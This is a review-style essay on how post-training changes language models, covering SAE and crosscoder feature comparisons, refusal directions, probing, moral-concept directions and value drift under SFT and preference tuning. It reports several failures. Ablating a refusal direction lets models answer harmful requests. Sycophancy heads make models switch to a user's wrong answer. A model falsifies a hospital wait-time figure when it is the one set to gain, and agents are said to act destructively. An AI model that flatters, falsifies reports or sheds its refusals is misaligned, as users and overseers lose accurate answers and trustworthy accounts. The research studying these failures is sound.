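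Galichin and colleagues then ran the same text through both models and kept the tokens whose activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. Even on these tokens, the base SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation was. But the two models had different features active. The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. Since each SAE keeps exactly 100 features active, the models shared between 18 and 67 of them. Any small disturbance would change some of the active features, because those near the cutoff for the top 100 easily swap places. Still, the results support what Galichin and colleagues call feature drift, in which fine-tuning changes when existing features are active and adds few new ones.

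In a more specific test, on refusal in Gemma 2 2B, they picked the 64 base-SAE features that were most selectively active on harmful requests in the chat model and combined them to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. Removing this approximation from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as removing the true direction did. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. When they chose the 64 features by their activity in the base model instead, removing the approximation left about 70% of responses safe, and adding it caused almost no refusals. Only five features were in both sets.

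The base model's dictionary therefore contains directions that can control refusal, but the base model doesn't activate them on harmful requests as the chat model does. But the approximation has a cosine similarity of only 0.51 to the true refusal direction, so it accounts for about a quarter of that direction's squared length ($0.51^2 \approx 0.26$). The rest could come from features the selection missed or from something fine-tuning added.

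### Similar activations, different features

Cosine similarity between activations can make two models look more alike than they are. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on logical inference, mathematics, tool use and harmful requests. The activations' cosine similarity to the originals stayed at or above 0.96 throughout. The SAE features diverged much more, with similarity in layer 22 falling to 0.56 after training on logical inference and to 0.71 after training on harmful requests.

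Two activations can have high cosine similarity even when their active features differ. Suppose every activation has a component of length 10 in a direction common to all text, plus a component of length 2 for whatever feature is active. If fine-tuning replaces feature A with feature B, the activation goes from $(10, 2, 0)$ to $(10, 0, 2)$. The cosine similarity is $100/104 \approx 0.96$, although the active feature is different. An SAE can absorb the common part into a constant vector that it adds to every reconstruction, so the change appears in its features.

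These experiments started from an instruction-tuned model, so they measure the effect of further fine-tuning, not the step from base model to assistant. Chopra also concludes that safety training is unusual in changing early layers most, but the evidence is weak. Safety training switched 30 features on or off in layer 7 and only 10 in layer 22, but the analysis recorded ten features for each unusual direction of change, so the counts only show that there were three such directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. By the similarity measure, safety training changed the features in layer 7 slightly less than training on mathematics or logical inference did.

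The shifts may also be concentrated in a few features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on mathematical reasoning mainly affected a small subset of SAE features.

### Crosscoders and the overcounting of new features

An SAE trained on the base model has no entry for a feature that exists only in the tuned model. In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder to address this. A crosscoder learns one dictionary from both models at once. On a given token, feature $j$ has a single activation $f_j$, but it has a separate vector for each model:

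$$h^{\text{base}} \approx b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

Here $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ are the feature's vectors in the base and chat models, and the $b$ terms are constants. If both vectors are long, the models share the feature. If the base vector is almost zero, the feature seems to belong only to the chat model. Lindsey and colleagues found such features, and a natural interpretation was that fine-tuning had created them.

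Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the training method produces many of these features by mistake. To keep few features active, the original crosscoder pays a penalty for each one, proportional to

$$f_j \left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert\right).$$

This causes two problems. First, it can erase a feature that is weak in the base model. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and the penalty has a weight of 0.3. Including the feature in the base reconstruction adds a penalty of $0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.03$ to the loss, while leaving it out adds a squared error of only $0.1^2 = 0.01$. Training therefore shrinks the base vector to zero, so a feature that fine-tuning only amplified looks new.

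The penalty can also split a shared feature in two. If the feature has a vector of length 1 in each model, one shared entry adds $1 + 1 = 2$ to the penalty. A chat-only entry and a separate base-only entry also add 2 in total, so the penalty does not favor the shared entry, which is the correct description. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

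To detect these errors, they measured how well each supposedly chat-only feature could explain the base model's activations. In a crosscoder trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features labeled chat-only also explained the base model's activations. They then trained a different kind of crosscoder, which keeps only the most active features in each batch of text and has no direct penalty on vector length. Most of its chat-only features were specific to the chat model, including features for harmful requests, for false statements by the user, and for questions about the model's own experiences. The last was over three times as active on "When were you scared?" as on "When are people scared?"

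But passing this test doesn't prove that a feature is new. Because $f_j$ is the same for both models on each token, a crosscoder can't represent a feature that is active on different inputs in the two models. Suppose the base model has a feature for violence in stories, and fine-tuning makes it active on requests for weapons as well. On those requests, the feature appears only in the chat model's activations, so the crosscoder may list it as chat-only. Minder and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their results are therefore compatible with feature drift, and some of their refusal features could be old features that are active on new inputs.

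*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* uses crosscoders and concludes that SFT for reasoning repurposes features shared by the base and fine-tuned models and suppresses some features found only in the base model. Splitting can inflate the number of base-only features too, so the finding about suppression depends on the type of crosscoder.

### Tokens that mark turns

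About 40% of the chat-only features in Minder and colleagues' improved crosscoder were active mainly on template tokens. To test whether these positions matter, they built hybrids of the base and chat models by replacing some of the base model's middle-layer activations and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured how far each hybrid's output probabilities were from the chat model's.

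Adding the most chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens measured, while the other half closed 6%. Using the chat model's activations only at template tokens, and the base model's everywhere else, worked as well as adding the most chat-specific half, or slightly better. Much of what the chat model's earlier layers contribute therefore seems to pass through a few positions between the request and the answer. Zhao and colleagues implicated the same positions in their refusal experiments.

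The difference in output is also concentrated in the first few tokens. In Minder and colleagues' tests, the gap between the unaltered hybrid and the chat model was more than three times as large over the first nine tokens as over the whole response. Lin and colleagues (2023) had earlier compared base and tuned models token by token and found nearly the same predictions at most positions, with the differences mostly in stylistic words. But a few early tokens can determine whether the rest of the answer is a refusal or a set of instructions. Lin and colleagues also found that a base model given a suitable prompt with a few examples can reproduce much of a tuned model's behaviour. This result is indirect evidence for reweighting, because a prompt can't add anything to the weights.

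### Represented but not used

These comparisons show which features the models share, but not whether the models use them correctly. Laubrock compared models' answers with what probes could extract from their activations, using tasks with known correct answers. The study covered six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo and Apertus families, and their post-trained versions.

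In the first task, the models judged whether German texts were by a person or an AI. There were 300 short chat messages, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries. Laubrock took each model's preference for "AI" over "human" as its score for a text, and measured accuracy with $d'$, which expresses how well scores separate two classes regardless of where the threshold for answering lies. If $A$ is the probability that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one, and $z$ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution, then

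$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(A).$$

A $d'$ of 0 is chance, and a $d'$ of 1 means the AI text scores higher than the human text in 76% of pairs. A negative $d'$ means the human text tends to score higher. A general bias towards answering "human" can't make $d'$ negative, because it lowers all the scores equally.

Probes separated the texts well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often near chance or below it. On identical prompts, post-training made these answers worse in 14 of 18 comparisons, with an average change in $d'$ of −0.34. For a model starting at chance, this would mean ranking about 40% of pairs correctly instead of 50%. When two more versions of the prompt were included, the average change was −0.29, although individual results varied considerably.

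The probe results don't establish that the models represented who wrote the texts but answered otherwise. The probes learned from labelled examples of each kind of text, which the models didn't have. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, so the probes may have detected ordinary differences in style. In three of the models, a probe trained on the newspaper segments ranked the chat messages in the wrong order, so there was no general representation of AI authorship for the answers to follow. A model that applied one fixed criterion for AI writing to every text would do well on some kinds of text and badly on others.

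The second task, judging statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", avoids most of these problems. Post-training mostly helped on this task. The table gives $d'$, with a maximum of 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
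| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly in every base model, yet four of the six models gave poor answers. The two Gemma figures are less reliable because the base models gave "True" and "False" a low combined probability. In Laubrock's data for OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe trained on simple statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", ranked negated statements in the wrong order because it tracked whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". The base models' answers may have followed the same signal, which would explain why they were poor. In both models, SFT was enough to fix the answers.

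### Early and middle layers

If post-training changed only the last step before the answer, the weights responsible for the change should be in the final layers. Laubrock tested this by model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. A base model and its tuned version can be stitched because they have the same structure and closely related activations.

On the textbook summaries, Apertus had a $d'$ of 0.43 before SFT and −0.04 after it. Combining the first 8 of its 32 layers from the SFT model with the other 24 from the base model gave −0.50, and the reverse combination gave 0.59. The early layers therefore determined the direction of the judgement. In OLMo 2, the change built up over roughly the first 14 layers. For negated statements, the important weights were in the middle layers, around 9 to 16.

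The Apertus hybrid with early SFT layers did worse than either original model, so stitching must have done more than transfer SFT's changes. Stitching did not disturb a control task in this way, but the models performed well on that task, and small disturbances matter more when performance is near chance. The results are good evidence that changes to the early weights are enough to alter the judgement, but they don't show exactly where the model computes it.

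Laubrock also used activation patching to find which parts of the prompt accounted for the change. In the authorship task, exchanging layer 16 activations at the question and answer cue after the text transferred the whole difference between the base and SFT models of Apertus and OLMo 2, while exchanging those at the text itself had no effect. The models represented the text in much the same way by that layer, but extracted different information from it at the later positions. The prompt had no chat template, so the important positions seem to be those where the task is stated, whether or not they contain template tokens.

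This division was less clear in earlier layers. In the lower layers of Apertus, the text's own activations carried roughly a quarter to two thirds of the difference. In OLMo 2, copying the fine-tuned model's layer 12 activations for a negated statement into the base model reproduced 82% of the improvement, so the base model's upper layers could already use them correctly. The figure was 75% when the statement came before the question, which shows that SFT changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement even before it reads the question. In Apertus, the statement's activations transferred at most 23% of the improvement. Post-training can therefore produce a similar improvement by changing how one model represents a statement and mainly how another uses that representation.

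### What 2,000 labels can change

Laubrock searched the SFT data of OLMo 2 and Apertus for examples of the two tasks. Both datasets contained thousands of requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. This might explain why post-training repaired one readout and damaged the other.

Laubrock tested whether training examples can set the direction of a readout by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 labelled judgements of news articles. One version of the judgements had correct labels and another had random ones. A third had labels based on how formal the text was, and a fourth used an unrelated question about the text's topic. The table shows $d'$ for the models' answers on new texts.

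| Test texts | Conversations only | With correct labels | With random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Local newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the models' answers on three kinds of text but made them worse on chat messages, even though probes could detect authorship in those messages about as well as before. Laubrock predicted that the trained models were judging chat messages by whatever distinguishes AI from human news. To check, Laubrock trained a probe on the base model's representations of news articles and applied it to the chat messages. The probe's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. The 0.68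 correlation fell only to about 0.6 after controlling for classifiers based on words or characters.

This is strong evidence that a little fine-tuning can make answers follow a signal that pretraining had already produced, even where the signal is misleading. It doesn't explain the decline after OLMo 2's official SFT. Training on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce that decline, but that run used only about 2% of the official conversations and low-rank updates, so it may have been too small to show the effect.

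### Agreeing with the user

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, describe a clear case of fine-tuning amplifying something already in the model. Sycophantic agreement occurs when a model answers a question correctly by itself but switches to a wrong answer after the user states it. They ran science questions through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with and without the user's wrong answer. In the run with the wrong answer, they then replaced the output of one attention head at a time with that head's output from the other run, and measured how much of the switch this undid.

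Two groups of attention heads mattered. One, in the first 17 layers, carries information about the user's opinion to the end of the prompt, and a later one retrieves the answer. On questions chosen because the model had switched its answer, patching just the four most important early heads cut the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

Both groups of heads, early and late, already exist in the base model. Seven of the ten most important early heads and nine of the ten most important late heads were the same before and after post-training. The late heads undid about 12% of the switch each in both models. The ten strongest early heads in the tuned model undid 11.6% each on average, compared with 5.1% for the same heads in the base model. Post-training therefore left answer retrieval almost unchanged but strengthened the influence of the stated opinion.

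The doubling is probably an overestimate, because Chen and colleagues chose these ten heads for their strength in the tuned model. Across all the early heads, the effect in the tuned model rose by 1.33 for each unit of effect in the base model, compared with 1.01 for the late heads. Only the tuned model's prompts had a chat template, which could also account for part of the increase.

The base model may have developed these heads to keep its output consistent with earlier text, rather than to please anyone. Its prompt stated the wrong answer as a fact, and pretraining generally favors continuations that agree with what came before. Post-training could have turned this into deference to users by strengthening the same heads.

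### What the feature comparisons leave out

SAEs and crosscoders describe only the part of the activations that they can reconstruct. Minder and colleagues found that, over full responses, the part their crosscoders failed to reconstruct carried at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the features did. The features were much more informative about the first few tokens, so these tools may be better at explaining how a response begins than how it continues. The study covered only one middle layer of a small model.

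Even a complete list of features would not show how they affect one another. In Laubrock's experiments and in Chen and colleagues' study, much of the difference lay in how information moved between positions, so exchanging activations between runs or models revealed effects that a list of features might not.

Anthropic's interpretability team had long sought a fuller description of models by breaking them into interpretable components and explaining how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced that the team now gives more weight to work that can help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activations and investigating the causes of misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's team away from complete reverse-engineering. Lindsey mainly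 cites the urgency of present safety problems, so Anthropic's change is not evidence against the comparisons here. But both teams are now less likely to soon produce a full account of what post-training changes in a large assistant.

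## Are moral concepts already present after pretraining?

A moral disposition depends on broad concepts such as cruelty, cheating and betrayal, as well as on narrow skills such as avoiding insults and refusing requests. If base models already represent these concepts, post-training may only have to change how a model uses them.

Many researchers who look for moral concepts in language models take their list of concepts from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham helped develop. It holds that moral judgement draws on distinct concerns with Care, Fairness, Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity, and later versions add Liberty. It also predicts that Care and Fairness, which protect individuals, form one cluster, and that Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity, which hold groups together, form another. Psychologists dispute the theory. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray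 argue that moral judgements largely reduce to perceived harm, and surveys in different societies don't consistently find the two clusters. A study that uses the theory can therefore show whether a model distinguishes the theory's categories, but not whether those categories are the right ones.

### Moral directions in seven base models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, compared the base and tuned versions of seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They started with one-sentence scenarios written by psychologists, such as a girl laughing when another student forgets her lines in a school play. GPT-5 mini then wrote more, bringing the total to about 200 for each moral foundation. At each layer, they computed a difference-in-means direction for each foundation, using a separate set of scenarios about breaches of social convention as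 the baseline.

Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. If the Care direction represents care, for example, posts labelled Care should have larger projections onto it than non-moral posts do. The expected difference appeared in all 35 pairings of a base model with a foundation, at the layer where the difference was largest. They conclude that moral structure emerges in pretraining and that post-training rewires it.

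The separation was weak, however. One measure was AUC, the probability that a random moral post has a larger projection than a random non-moral one, where 0.5 is chance. Every pairing exceeded 0.55, but the median across base models was only 0.56 for Loyalty and 0.61 for Authority. Qwen2.5 7B had the highest average, 0.66. If the projections follow bell curves of equal width and there are equal numbers of each kind of post, the best cut-off would classify only 62% of posts correctly at an AUC of 0.66, and 54% at 0.56.

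These figures may also be slightly inflated, because Yu and colleagues chose the best layer using the same posts. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the directions pointed the wrong way at a third of layers on average, giving non-moral posts larger projections than moral ones. We would expect this at about half of layers if the directions carried no information.

But the test was also hard, because the directions came from single sentences in a fixed style and had to work on varied Reddit posts, whose labels depend on human judgement. A low AUC could therefore mean that the directions transfer poorly to a new kind of text, even if the model represents the concepts well.

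### Six probes with something in common

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, controlled the texts more closely. For each of six foundations, the study used 40 Claude-generated pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, with similar length, structure and topic. A linear probe for each foundation learned to distinguish the moral sentences from the neutral ones using the activations of OLMo 2 1B, a base model.

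Every probe reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer, though on only 16 test sentences. Accuracy was at least 94% in the first layer, where the model has done little processing, so word meanings may be enough to make most of these distinctions. On the untrained network the probes were at chance (51%), so they depended on something the model had learned. They averaged 73% after 1,000 steps of pretraining and 97% after 5,000, so the model acquired these distinctions early in pretraining.

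The angles between the directions are more informative than the accuracies. The six moral directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26. Six probes for non-moral properties, including tense, topic and sentiment, reached the same peak accuracy, but their directions had an average similarity of only 0.013. If about a quarter of each moral direction's squared length lay along one shared direction and the rest were specific to that foundation, every pair would have a similarity of about 0.26. The model therefore seems to represent the six foundations as partly related, rather than with a single feature for "this is a moral matter" or six unrelated ones.

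However, the shared part may be a general signal for emotion rather than morality, since moral sentences are usually more emotional than neutral ones. Only one of the six non-moral probes concerned sentiment, so the comparison couldn't reveal a component that several emotional concepts share. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that this is unresolved.

Neither study found the theory's two clusters. In OLMo 2 1B, the statistical test could not have confirmed them, because six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, which makes 0.10 the lowest possible p-value. The actual values were 0.40 or higher. In 12 of Yu and colleagues' 14 models, Fairness was closer to Authority than to Care. Loyalty and Authority were close together in all 14, which fits poorly with the claim that each foundation has its own direction. The studies' results differ on Sanctity, which was often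 grouped with Care in OLMo 2 1B but stood apart in most of the other models.

Yu and colleagues take the separability of the foundations as support for theories that morality involves several concerns, over theories that it is based on harm alone. This is a weak argument, because the foundations also differ in topic. Posts about authority tend to mention bosses and governments, while posts about care tend to mention pain and illness. A model could separate them by topic even if all human moral judgement were based on harm.

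Their own analysis of SAE features shows that the labels can fit loosely. Some of the features most aligned with the Care direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct respond to descriptions of extreme suffering. But a feature labelled Authority responds to job titles such as "assistant professor", and a feature labelled Fairness responds to discussions of how good a study's evidence is.

### Dilemmas without a verdict

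A model might represent moral considerations separately but combine them into a verdict when they conflict. Reblitz-Richardson tested probes on 300 dilemmas, 20 for each pair of moral foundations. In one dilemma, which sets Care against Authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony.

For each pair of foundations, Reblitz-Richardson trained a new probe to distinguish dilemmas between the two from neutral sentences. On average, about 12% of the squared length of the probe's direction lay in the plane spanned by the directions of the two conflicting foundations, compared with 4% for planes of unrelated foundations. The two foundations contributed almost equally. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the conflict between the foundations rather than a judgement that resolves it.

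The results show that both considerations are present, but they provide little evidence about whether the model has resolved the conflict. If the model favoured Care in half of the nurse-like dilemmas and Authority in the other half, a direction fitted to all of them would still look balanced. To detect which consideration the model favours, a probe would have to compare dilemmas that the model resolves in different ways. Most of the direction also lay outside all six moral directions, perhaps because the dilemmas read like short stories while the earlier sentences were plain statements.

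### What post-training does to the directions

The effect of post-training on the moral directions varied by model. In Llama 3.1 8B, post-training increased the separation between Care posts and non-moral posts by 0.35 standard deviations. In Mistral 7B, the separation for Sanctity grew by 0.25. In Qwen2.5 7B, separation fell for all five foundations, by 0.09 to 0.34. Llama 3.1 70B changed little.

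Yu and colleagues measured both versions of each model at the layer that worked best for the base version. This choice favours the base model, so part of the decline in Qwen could be due only to a change in which layer works best. The same bias can't explain the increase in Llama. Llama's directions also became more consistent, pointing the wrong way at 4% of layers, down from 33%.

In his work on refusal, Reblitz-Richardson tracked a group of three moral directions across training checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, they already had a cosine similarity of 0.87 to their final pretrained form. SFT then rotated them by about 40 degrees, while preference tuning and reinforcement learning barely moved them. A probe could identify moral content perfectly at every stage, so SFT changed how the model encodes this content without making it harder to detect.

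To test whether the directions affect answers, Yu and colleagues added them to the activations while models rated statements in a moral questionnaire from 1 to 5. They varied the length of the added vector up to 20% of the typical length of an activation. In 68 of 70 model-foundation pairs, the rating for the foundation rose or fell almost in proportion to the length of the added vector.

The count of 68 is weaker evidence than it seems. The search covered every layer to find one with a positive and nearly linear response, and small pushes usually have nearly linear effects. Running the same search on random directions would show how often it succeeds by chance.

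The size of the response is more interesting, because it changed with post-training:

| Model | Rating change per unit of push, base | Rating change per unit of push, tuned | Effect of the largest push (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.42 | 0.08 points, then 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.13 | 2.62 | 0.03 points, then 0.52 |

In the four Qwen models, post-training had the opposite effect, cutting the response to between a quarter and a half of its former size. Reweighting would produce roughly this pattern, as a direction from pretraining gained influence over answers in some models and lost it in others. But each version had its own best layer, so the figures don't measure changes in a single fixed connection. Base models also have less training in answering questionnaires, which could weaken the response in the Llama and Mistral base models.

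Steering also had some effect beyond the theory's own questionnaire. When Yu and colleagues pushed models from Authority towards Care, six scores on a separate questionnaire about personal values moved in the predicted direction 76% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. However, two of the six scores are averages that largely repeat the others. Answers to a question about political views moved as predicted in only 4 of 14 models.

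### Can a base model make moral judgements?

Recognizing that a sentence is about cruelty is easier than judging whether an act is wrong. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested four base models on everyday claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". When asked directly, the base Llama 3.1 8B did barely better than chance, and its chat version scored about eight percentage points higher.

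They then used Internal Coherence Maximization, which needs no human labels. It starts by labelling a few claims true or false at random, then repeatedly proposes new labels. It tends to keep those that the base model can better predict from the other labelled claims, while removing contradictions. The resulting labels matched human judgements at least 81% of the time in all four models, better than the chat models did even with many labelled examples in the prompt.

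This suggests that the base models had learned much of what people consider right and wrong but didn't show it when asked directly. Similarly, the previous section described base models that represented negated statements correctly but misjudged them. However, both benchmarks in the study are several years older than the models, so the pretraining data may have included some of the labelled examples.

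The gains were uneven on the second benchmark, ETHICS. On commonsense morality, Llama 3.1 8B went from 65% to 86% and Mistral 7B from 67% to 96%, but on utilitarian questions they reached only 60%. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people, but their sample question is simpler. The model has to pick the more pleasant of two afternoons of hide-and-seek with a younger brother, one in which he giggles and one in which he gets tired enough to nap. Models may do badly on such questions because the answers are partly a matter of taste.

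Moral verdicts also seem to depend on components that models use for normative judgements in general. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) looked for the attention heads that determine whether a model continues "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong". In all 14 models, the same heads were also used for every other kind of normative judgement tested. Removing them reduced the difference between the models' answers on acceptable and unacceptable ETHICS scenarios by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for removing ten random heads.

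The models represented whether a judgement was moral or of some other kind. But removing the direction that carried this information weakened moral verdicts by only a few per cent in the eight models tested.

### Representing cruelty and objecting to it

Suppose a model has a direction in its activations that separates cruel acts from kind ones with perfect accuracy, and a user asks for the most hurtful thing to say to a grieving friend. One version of the model uses the direction to classify the request as cruel and refuses. Another uses it to compare possible remarks and picks the cruelest. A probe would give the same perfect result for both, because it tests only whether the model represents the distinction, not how the model uses it.

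A model cares about cruelty, in the sense that matters for a moral disposition, if recognising cruelty reliably makes the model less likely to take part in it. The model probably has to represent cruelty for this to happen, but representing it isn't enough. For example, the OLMo models that Li and colleagues pretrained on 4chan posts became better at recognising toxic language and also produced more of it.

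A model can endorse a value on a questionnaire without acting on it. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten chat models a standard values questionnaire and then had them choose between courses of action in 3,000 situations drawn from Reddit. Across ten values, such as security and benevolence, the correlation between the ratings and the choices was only about 0.3. It was 0.4 for 47 human participants, so people are inconsistent too. The choices were themselves answers to multiple-choice questions, which are limited evidence of how a model would act.

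*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares a model's judgement of what someone should do with its own choice in the same situation. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where emergency patients wait 38 minutes on average. A figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. When asked what Dana should do, OLMo 3 7B Instruct consistently chose to report 38 minutes, but when told that it was Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

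In 19% of the scenarios where the model was tempted or clearly contradicted itself, it usually took the action it had judged wrong. Some of this came from the format, because the model could reason before judging but had to act immediately. In matching scenarios without the incentive, the figure was still 10%. The difference between the two figures was barely distinguishable from zero, but a more sensitive measure based on the model's probabilities also found that the incentive widened the gap between the model's judgments and its actions.

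Pretraining alone does not determine whether this gap appears. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had it, while Tulu 3, which other developers trained from the same base model, showed no detectable gap. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the gap grows sharply when models work as autonomous agents, and that some models that score well on moral judgement still act destructively when their goals conflict.

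Both OLMo 3 and Meta's Llama acted more in line with their own judgements when they reasoned about the stakes first. This may not mean that reasoning gave their moral concepts more influence. Reblitz-Richardson also tested cases in which following a written approval rule would harm someone who wasn't present, and reasoning still moved OLMo 3 towards following the rule.

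## Which stage of training sets the values a model expresses?

Base models already represent many moral concepts, but a model can represent a concept without acting on it. To find out which stage of training shapes the values a model expresses, researchers can change one stage and keep the others the same. If two models share a base but express different values after SFT on different data, the SFT data caused the difference. If two models had different pretraining text but identical post-training, any difference that remains comes from pretraining. Each design measures only the stage it varies, so an experiment that starts every model from the same base can't show that pretraining contributed nothing.

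### Tracking stances through post-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) varied the post-training of the base versions of Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion). They tracked the models' stances on contested topics across checkpoints.

The researchers took their questions from a collection of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries. After removing purely factual ones, they grouped the rest into 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and sampled 50 from each. One question was, "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At each checkpoint, the model wrote five answers to every question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

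Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's average probability over a training stage. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the probability comes close to its highest or lowest point. If support for immigration rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and levels off a tenth of the way through SFT, the drift magnitude is 0.2 and the drift time is 0.1.

The SFT experiments compared two popular datasets meant to teach models to follow instructions: WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training it on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral stance by only 0.01 and that of a supportive stance by 0.15. The models had picked up these stances from the data. Among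 the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

This is good evidence that SFT data can set a model's stances, because the base model was the same in both runs. It is less clear that a stance amounts to a value. GPT-3.5 often declined to take sides, and a model that imitates its answers may have learned a cautious way of writing rather than a commitment to neutrality.

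Google DeepMind (2026) reports similar evidence from much larger models in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. The team applied SFT alone to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining. The resulting models behaved much like the production versions, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The tests covered alignment dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and opportunities to cheat on a programming task. Because the team didn't vary pretraining, it attributes the behavior to pretraining and SFT together, and it warns that other model families may differ.

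### Why preference tuning often has little to work with

Bhatia and colleagues next applied preference tuning to their SFT models, using two common datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared DPO with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses a separate reward model, and SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. They conclude that preference tuning caused little or no drift in the values the models expressed.

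Preference tuning moved stances less than WildChat did, but it did move them. With UltraFeedback, the largest change in any stance was 0.13 for abortion, 0.18 for immigration and 0.27 for climate change. The climate figure is larger than the 0.15 by which Alpaca raised support for immigration.

Bhatia and colleagues explain the small changes by a small value gap. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers take similar stances and differ in length, tone or style. The DPO loss shows why this matters. If each answer $y$ takes one stance $s$, its probability is the probability of that stance times the probability of the wording given the stance. The logarithm in the loss therefore splits in two:

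$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s\mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid s,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid s,x)}.$$

DPO subtracts this quantity for the rejected answer from the same quantity for the preferred one. When both answers support immigration, the stance term is the same for both and cancels. The loss then depends only on wording, and the model's stance can change only as a side effect. Pairs whose two answers take different stances can also offset one another. If the preferred answer supports immigration in 52 of 100 such pairs and opposes it in the other 48, most of their effect on the model's stance cancels.

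To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a wide gap. For each of 9,453 prompts, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. They labeled the supporting answer as preferred in one version of the dataset and the opposing answer as preferred in the other. The table shows how much each method changed the smaller Llama model's support for immigration with this dataset, next to the change they report for UltraFeedback.

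| Method | UltraFeedback | Synthetic pairs, support preferred |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 |

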